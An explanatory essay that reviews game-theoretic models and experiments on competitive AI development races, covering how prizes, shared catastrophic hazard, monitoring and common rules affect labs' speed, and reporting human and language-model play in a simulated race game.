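Suppose five firms are racing and one of them will certainly reach AGI. AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 150, and a 50% chance of earning the winner 100. Winning is worth −25 on average. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it can expect −65. If it leaves and the others carry on, it can expect −75, assuming its exit doesn't change the risk. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but no firm gains by leaving while the others continue.

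*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concluded that such a race stops only if firms bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculated how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. But as Shavell argued, once a firm's liability exceeds its assets, adding more doesn't change what its owners stand to lose. Courts therefore can't make waiting worthwhile if the liability needed exceeds the firm's assets.

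These models also help explain why the head of an AI company might ask for regulation while racing. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm may want one out of self-interest. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. More money can make a race between a few firms safer, because they can spend some of it on safety, but it makes a crowded race more dangerous.

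Competition can also delay AI releases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms may release products too early if being first pays, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

### What a month of delay is worth

None of these models quantifies how much faster competing labs would go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* identical labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

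In Gan's model, using a capable AI system is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer at that level. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not make them.

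Lab *i*'s payoff is

exp(−(*H*₁ + … + *H*ₙ)/*N*) × exp(−*rT*ᵢ) × (*Πp*ᵢ + *B*),

where the sum runs over all *N* labs. The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, and *H* measures the hazard built up at each lab's speed. The second factor reduces the payoff for arriving late, where *T*ᵢ is the lab's arrival time in months and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The last factor is what the lab has at the end. It keeps a business worth *B* if it survives, and wins an additional prize *Π* with probability *p*ᵢ. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(*κ*), so a high *κ* makes the contest close to winner-take-all.

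Gan defines the *value of a month*, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of *H* means the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so the hazard itself isn't quite a probability.

A lab that arrives a month later avoids only *V*/*N* of the industry's hazard, because its own research produces one *N*th of the total. The delay costs it *r* through discounting and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* through worse odds of winning, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs could have at the end. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by *N* gives the point where racing labs stop slowing down:

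*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If one rule sets the same speed for all the labs, they settle where *V* = *r*. A shared delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and the rule reflects the whole hazard. Gan's baseline has three labs, a monthly discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5.

| Part of the racing condition | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, which a common rule also counts | *r* | 0.25% |
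| Hazard that each lab ignores because it falls on the others | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| Better odds of winning the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5% |
| Total | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | About 8.3% |

A racing lab would delay another month only if doing so reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a shared rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

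### Racing and the common rule

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
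| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, and it is based only on the labs' own payoffs. The best speed could change if we also counted harm to everyone else or what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. In these cases, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard instead, labs don't always speed up when others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

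Even at full speed, a catastrophe would probably not come early, because three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of the eighteen months, when capability rises fastest. The labs have a calculated 71% chance of getting through the first fifteen months safely. If they do, the chance of catastrophe in the final three is still 65%.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

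Gan compares two reasons why racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow. The labs compete for a prize, and each ignores most of the hazard it creates for the others. How much each reason matters depends on which Gan removes first.

If the prize stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and ending the prize's dependence on speed then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending that dependence closes 65% of the gap.

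The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning. Removing either cause therefore weakens the other, so it would be wrong to quote the 91% alone as the share of the danger that competition causes.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

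If every lab in Gan's model published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. They would all have the same level of capability, so speed wouldn't help any one of them win the prize. A lab that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward a little and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so it would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

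In practice, labs do not publish all their findings immediately. When they delay or withhold findings, they regain a reason to race. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read what labs publish.

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's speed, the chance of catastrophe falls by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule. The lab's two rivals reduce their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. But if the prize is small compared with the business that every surviving lab keeps, rivals speed up when one lab slows down slightly. UChicago Harris's account of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model describes rivals' responses more optimistically.

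The lone careful lab also arrives about four years after its rivals, so its chance of winning falls from one-third to about 1%, by direct calculation from Gan's formulas. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, although its chance of surviving rises from 25% to 43%. It keeps its basic business in the model, so losing the race doesn't eliminate it. But if it needed the prize to raise money for the next generation of models, selection would remove it, even though its caution had made everyone safer.

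Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from going faster as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by leading labs to do more safety work. But if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would use the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort, a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4%. Gan did not measure how well the audits would work.

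### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan assumed the main inputs rather than estimating them from the behaviour of real labs. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose the value of *κ* that makes racing labs pick that share. The model therefore calculates how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for labs to race that fast, but provides no evidence that the prize rewards speed that strongly.

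The results depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, Gan can't attribute the assumed race to the prize at all, because discounting and the ignored hazard alone would make labs go even faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

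If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of *κ* leads the labs to choose a 50% research share. A short takeoff has the same 75% chance of catastrophe spread over fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous. Slowing down adds more of these months, which offsets more of the benefit of the extra safety research. If Gan keeps *κ* at its baseline value, the labs put all the computing power they can into capability research.

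The labs in Gan's model also fix their research share at the start, so a lab can't wait to see whether a rival slows down, and it can't speed up again if the rival cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at every moment.

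## When rivals can see each other's progress and slow down

A firm that speeds up gains on its rival only until the rival speeds up too. If the rival notices and responds within a month, the first firm has gained only a month, and both firms are now moving at the dangerous pace. A firm that expects this has much less reason to speed up.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, and rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster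 permanently ends both firms' profits. Existing models above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up with them.

Firm *i* earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing. Pacing, in this model, means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

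In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 3 per unit of time. The paper doesn't specify the unit. If it is ten years, a firm's profit rises by 20% a year from its own progress at full speed and falls by 10% a year from its rival's, and the discount rate is 30% a year.

A steadily growing profit is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate + hazard) years of today's profit, where the hazard is the yearly chance of losing everything, which works like extra discounting. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year without the hazard and are worth 4 years of today's profit. A leader that paces while the follower races is also safe, because the leader would be the first to cross the threshold, but its profit doesn't grow.

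| Yearly hazard while racing | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone, with a very long lead | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Only racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 2.86 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Only pacing |

An equilibrium here is a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. At 3%, the firms can't keep pacing because each would do better by breaking away, even if that started a race. At 15%, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever happens. At 9%, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither wants to be the only one doing it.

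In general, racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and pacing is the only equilibrium if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*. In the example, these cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. When the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, the paper uses an *effective hazard* instead, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. If *R* is the value of racing forever, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*). In the paper's own example, the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, and the effective hazard is 9% a year.

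### What the leader expects

Between the two cutoffs, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do later. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and the follower would need a year at full speed to reach the same capability. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after two years. Racing from the start is worth 3.45 years of the leader's current profit. Slowing down is worth 3.70 (calculated directly from the paper's formulas) if the follower also slows down after catching up, but 3.40 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to rejoin the race. The leader therefore gives up its lead only if it trusts the follower to slow down.

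Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it has caught up. This response keeps restraint stable because a firm that breaks away from a tie gets a joint race worth 3.45 instead of joint pacing worth 4. A cruder plan, in which both firms pace until either one races and then both race forever, can work for the same reason.

However, firms can get too far ahead of safety to be willing to pause. With a constant hazard of 9% in the same example, if safety needed more than about 15 months to catch up, two tied firms above the threshold would race forever rather than wait. A leader more than about three years ahead of its rival would also keep racing, because it would lose too much of its lead by waiting. A dominant leader may therefore be harder to slow down than one with a rival close behind.

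### Safety progress, patience and the prize

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hazard is constant, the cutoffs fall to 4% and 8%, so a hazard of 9% now rules out racing. But when the hazard grows in proportion to distance, the cutoffs never fall to zero, so racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

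A greater hazard also favours pacing. Patience favours it only if the hazard grows with distance, because the most dangerous years then come late in the race, and patient firms give those years more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

A larger reward for leading would widen the range of danger levels at which firms can stay in a race that both would like to end. If a firm's own progress raised its profit by 25% a year instead of 20%, and its rival's progress lowered it by 15% instead of 10%, the formulas would still give a lower cutoff of 5%, but the upper cutoff would rise to 12.5%.

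An arrangement that suits both firms can still be unsafe. The paper finds that if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, both firms can do better by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI developers usually have more capable models in the laboratory than on the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model and it creates neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore builds a lead for the whole lag before its rival can react.

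The longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard. In the example, direct calculation with a constant hazard gives a longest lag of about five months for a hazard of 5.5% a year, ten months for 6%, and six years for 9%. At 10% or more, pacing survives any lag, because a secret lead isn't worth the danger. But racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag. If two tied firms are racing and only one slows down, the danger doesn't fall, because its rival still moves the frontier.

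According to the paper, firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside group such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) track their research from within. But the assumption that undeployed models are harmless is a strong one. The METR report that the paper cites on the gap between internal and public models is about the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

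Openness can also intensify a race by showing rivals that they are close in capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states cut safety drastically when they learn this, although on balance public information was still less risky than private information.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop but never restart. Only development is dangerous in this model, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning safely. At some level of capability, a firm would rather stop than advance, even if its rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

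This point can come very late. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the chance that a disaster has already happened reaches 22%. If a more capable firm takes a larger share, the figure is between 44% and 78%, depending on the equilibrium. These percentages are calculated directly from the paper's formulas. As in Gan's decomposition, much of the danger comes from the reward for being ahead.

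If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

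At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." A firm that wanted the race to end would give this answer, but so might a firm that expected its competitors would never all pause.

### Why another model predicts a rush

Tan (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, players would rather race at a loss than leave the race to a rival. Either of two players can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. Suppose deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 100. If there is no disaster, the player that deployed gets a reward of 60 and the other gets nothing.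 The leader can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10, or −30, while the follower can expect −50.

The disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out of the comparison between leading and following. In this example, players rush to deploy once the reward exceeds 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. If the loss from the disaster were 200 instead of 100, players would still rush above 20, but the reward would have to exceed 220 for deployment to have a positive expected value. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

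A player that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to rush. In this example, if it thinks its own chance of avoiding disaster is 50% and its rival's is 40%, it will deploy for almost no reward to prevent the rival from going first. This motive gets stronger the worse the player expects a disaster to be.

Tan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore differ on the effect of warnings. In one model, a minor accident that convinced firms of the danger would raise the effective hazard and favour pacing. In the other, the same accident would change nothing or speed up the race, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

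Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. Each player faces the same danger whether it leads or follows, so the danger can't affect its choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also both hold back, which removes the danger, so its size affects their choices. Deployment in Tan's model is also a single, irreversible act that leaves the rival no time to respond, and the follower gets roughly nothing. If a follower could count on about 45% of the reward in the example, the players would wait as long as was best for both.

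The two models may describe different stages of one race. Rivals have time to respond when progress is gradual and a lead of a few months earns only somewhat higher profits, but not when a single release could settle the contest for good. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race early on, when developers can see that a rival is far from ready. Near the end, a laggard might instead learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe system first.

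### Waiting to learn

A firm may also wait because it expects to understand the technology better later. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two rival states that gain knowledge at random over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The danger disappears once a state reaches the highest level of knowledge.

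A laggard holds back if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or too weak to have a real chance of winning, so the danger rises if it catches up. But if it badly wants to avoid the leader's victory and isn't far behind, it cuts corners on safety, and catching up then reduces the danger.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can reasonably wait, and above 20% the leader can too. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to stop waiting. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, because both states would already be using their most powerful version.

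### Whether the fast firms are the ones that remain

Selection favours speed only if a fast firm can pull ahead of a careful one and stay ahead. This may never happen if firms can see each other's progress and the danger to their own profits is high enough. A firm that would like to overtake a careful rival expects the rival to speed up too, so it stays at the safe pace and neither falls behind. At intermediate levels of danger, identical firms with identical rewards might all race in one industry and all keep to the safe pace in another. In that case, seeing only fast developers at the front would not show that competition had removed the careful ones, or that those in front would refuse to slow down together.

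The danger has to threaten the firms themselves, though. Suppose the hazard in the earlier example is 9% a year, but half of the possible disasters would hurt other people without reducing the firms' profits. The firms would then act as if the hazard were 4.5%, which is below the lower cutoff of 5%, so racing would be the only equilibrium. The same would happen if they underestimated the hazard by half. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard exactly, but real developers have to estimate it and may disagree.

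The paper's model also has only two firms. A third developer that never slowed down would keep pushing the frontier past the threshold, so the other two would give up growth and still face the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, but only if each sees immediately when another stops and knows that all of them are rational.

These models also assume that a firm cannot go bankrupt by being slow. If investors lost patience with slow growth, a firm that paced itself could be forced to close. In the example with a 9% hazard, racing would be worth more than pacing if each pacing firm had more than a 4% chance of closing each year and racing firms faced no such risk.

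## Experiments on risk-taking in races and tournaments

The models of racing and pacing assume that firms foresee what their rivals will do and respond sensibly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had them race each other for money. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 completed the task.

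### A race between two people

Each participant played the role of a company with one competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the final round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

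Players also earned a little in each round. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Choosing Unsafe could hurt a player only at the end of the race, when they might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback. The chance of one was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

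The table shows what a player could expect to earn if neither player ever varied their choice.

| Cap on the setback risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With the two higher caps, a pair does much better if both play Safe. But a single Unsafe move beats a rival who always plays Safe, because a player who leads by any margin wins the whole reward. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, one Unsafe move adds only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

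Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, so they could not choose predictions to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and expected people's taste for risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, people played Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap, even though two players who always play Unsafe can expect to earn 27 under the lower cap and only 7 under the higher one.

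The experimenters measured each participant's taste for risk before the race by offering a choice of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70. In the fullest regression, participants who chose the boldest gamble were about 3 percentage points less likely to play Unsafe than those who chose the safest. The margin of error runs from about 10 points less likely to 5 points more likely, so a small effect in either direction is possible. The result fits Ostler's argument that a competitor's bold choices are weak evidence of a bold temperament.

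The researchers added the 10% cap later, after people had not behaved as the original model predicted. Under this cap, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and simple comparisons with the two higher caps give *p*-values of 0.027 and 0.016. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and a value below 0.05 is usually called significant.) But those comparisons treat paired players as independent, although they were responding to each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of players under the 10% cap, compared with 23% and 43% under the others. Regressions that account for pairing and nationality show no significant difference between the caps.

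### What went before an Unsafe move

After neither prediction held, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Such patterns are hypotheses to test in the next experiment, since anyone who searches long enough will find some by chance.

The table gives estimates from three of their models. A positive estimate means an Unsafe move became more likely. With an estimate of 0.607, for example, a 50% chance of playing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

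| What came before | Main model | Main model with the player's first move | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| The player's own last move was Unsafe | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (*p* < 0.001) |
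| The player's first move was Unsafe | Left out | 0.217 (*p* < 0.1) | Left out |

The rival's last move is the best-supported of these predictors, but its strength depends on the model. The preregistered model gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Without this adjustment, two players who both like playing Unsafe may appear to be responding to each other. The adjustment reduces the estimate by more than half, leaving it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

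The evidence that falling behind makes people play Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position is significant in only one of the three models, and the estimates in the table apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the same model implies that being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170 if the rival had chosen Safe). Being ahead also goes with slightly more Unsafe play in a simpler version that averages over these situations, but that effect is not significant.

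Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. An experiment could isolate this effect by pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random.

### Why the winners had played Unsafe more often

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did. This is the finding closest to the claim that races leave risk-takers in front, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put the gap at 16 percentage points when they reanalysed the data. (Fernández Domingos and Han are also among the authors of that paper.)

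The rules guaranteed that the player who finished ahead had chosen Unsafe more often, because both players in a race play the same number of rounds and each Unsafe move adds half a step more than a Safe one. We can therefore learn about people only from how much more often that player chose Unsafe.

The size of the gap isn't remarkable either. If all players tossed a coin for every move in a nine-round race, the winners of untied races would have played Unsafe about 23 percentage points more often than the losers, by direct calculation. Counting tied races as no difference lowers this to about 19 points. The real gap may be smaller because rivals tended to play alike. So the winners' conduct here isn't evidence of a taste for risk, because players with no preference would have produced the same pattern.

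The setback then hits the boldest winners most often. Suppose the cap is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. A winner who played Unsafe three times keeps the reward with probability 70%, while one who played Unsafe eight times keeps it with probability 20%. The winners who keep their reward would therefore look more cautious than winners in general, so how bold the survivors look depends on whether we count them before or after the setback.

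### A model with four strategies

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. The population contains four:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

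If strategy A earns *f*(A) on average and strategy B earns *f*(B), a player using B who compares the two switches to A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*f*(A) − *f*(B)))).

The number *β* measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. Players also switch to a random strategy now and then.

When *β* is 2, earnings matter so much that one strategy nearly takes over. It is Always Unsafe under the 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe under the 60% cap and Conditionally Safe under the 90% cap. According to Pham and colleagues, the model predicts Unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time, respectively. People's choices were far from these predictions under all three caps, and under the 90% cap they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

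The model comes much closer when *β* is only 0.01. A player then copies a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own only 62% of the time, so imitation is mostly random. The model now reproduces the higher level of Unsafe play under the 10% cap and the small difference between the other two conditions. This is a weak test, because the researchers chose *β* to fit three numbers they already had. It shows only that copying a rival's moves could sustain the behaviour they saw.

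Conditionally Safe players succeed under the 90% cap because finishing second spares them the setback. Against an Unsafe rival, such a player loses half a step in the first round and never makes it up, so the player always finishes second. Finishing second wouldn't protect a real developer from a shared hazard, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm that developer too.

Always Safe is never an equilibrium in this model, even under the 90% cap, because a rival can beat it by playing Unsafe once and then Safe for the rest of the race.

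### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three of Google's Gemini Flash models ranged from 73% to 83%, while people averaged 56%.

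The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The table shows the share of moves that were Unsafe under each cap, for the five models with published breakdowns and for people (from the second round onwards).

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
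| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, barely predicted what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every move under the 10% cap and on almost none under the 90% cap. This policy benefits both players, because two players who always make the same choice earn more from Unsafe only when the cap is below about 13%.

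People were also more varied than any of the models. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while three patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's races and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's. A simulated industry made of copies of one model would therefore have far less of the variety that selection requires than a real industry has.

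Changing a one-sentence description of the company's executive from very cautious to very keen on risk raised the models' rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, measured by a gamble they chose before the race, had barely predicted how they played. The two findings are compatible because the description works as an instruction, whereas the gamble only measured a preference people already had.

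It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game.

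In theory, players should take more risk when they have more competitors. Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies, and neither took steadily more risk as the number of companies increased.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Adding a company also changed the earnings in each round and lengthened the instructions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of competition. Each combination of model, cap and group size had only ten races.

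In these larger races, the rules can again mislead an observer about how position affects risk-taking. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that leading didn't cause the extra risk-taking. Copies of the model that had already played Unsafe a lot were more likely to be in front, and they kept playing it.

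### Tournaments in the laboratory

Older experiments test the incentive more directly because only winning is at stake. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two people choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. They varied one player's initial lead and the correlation between the outcomes of the two players' risky strategies.

The correlation matters because a leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, as the leading laboratory does in Cabral's superconductor example. Suppose again that a leader is 1 unit ahead of a laggard whose gamble has a standard deviation of 2. The laggard wins 31% of the time if the leader plays safe, and 36% if the leader takes an independent gamble of the same size. But if the two gambles have a correlation of 0.9, the laggard wins only 13% of the time. In this example, a leader who expects the laggard to gamble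 does better by gambling too whenever the correlation is above one half.

The participants mostly did what Nieken and Sliwka's model predicted, so people can follow this reasoning in a simple game with one opponent and known odds. Managers choosing a research method have to guess both the odds and how likely their method and their rival's are to succeed or fail together. The experiment can't show how well managers make those guesses.

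People also take risks in contests when they have no strategic reason to. In tournaments run by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015), most participants chose *dominated* strategies, meaning that another choice would have been better for them whatever the others did, and they took more risk as the game went on. They took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, and when they weren't told what each round's winner had chosen. The winner's choice in one round strongly affected how much risk the others took in the next.

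This experiment separates the effects of imitation and incentives better than most evidence about firms can. Participants copied risk-taking that wasn't in their interest, and hiding the winners' choices made them more careful even though the reward stayed the same. Unlike survivorship bias, this effect doesn't require losers to disappear from view, only that everyone looks at the winner.

### Fund managers who are behind in June

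Investment fund managers compete in a yearly tournament with real money. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investment tends to flow to the funds that did best in the calendar year, and that investors reward a move up at the top of the rankings more than they punish a move down at the bottom. A manager trailing at mid-year therefore has a reason to gamble, and much of any loss falls on the fund's investors.

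Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They compared how much each fund's returns varied between the first and second halves of each year. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were winning, as the theory of laggards' gambles predicts.

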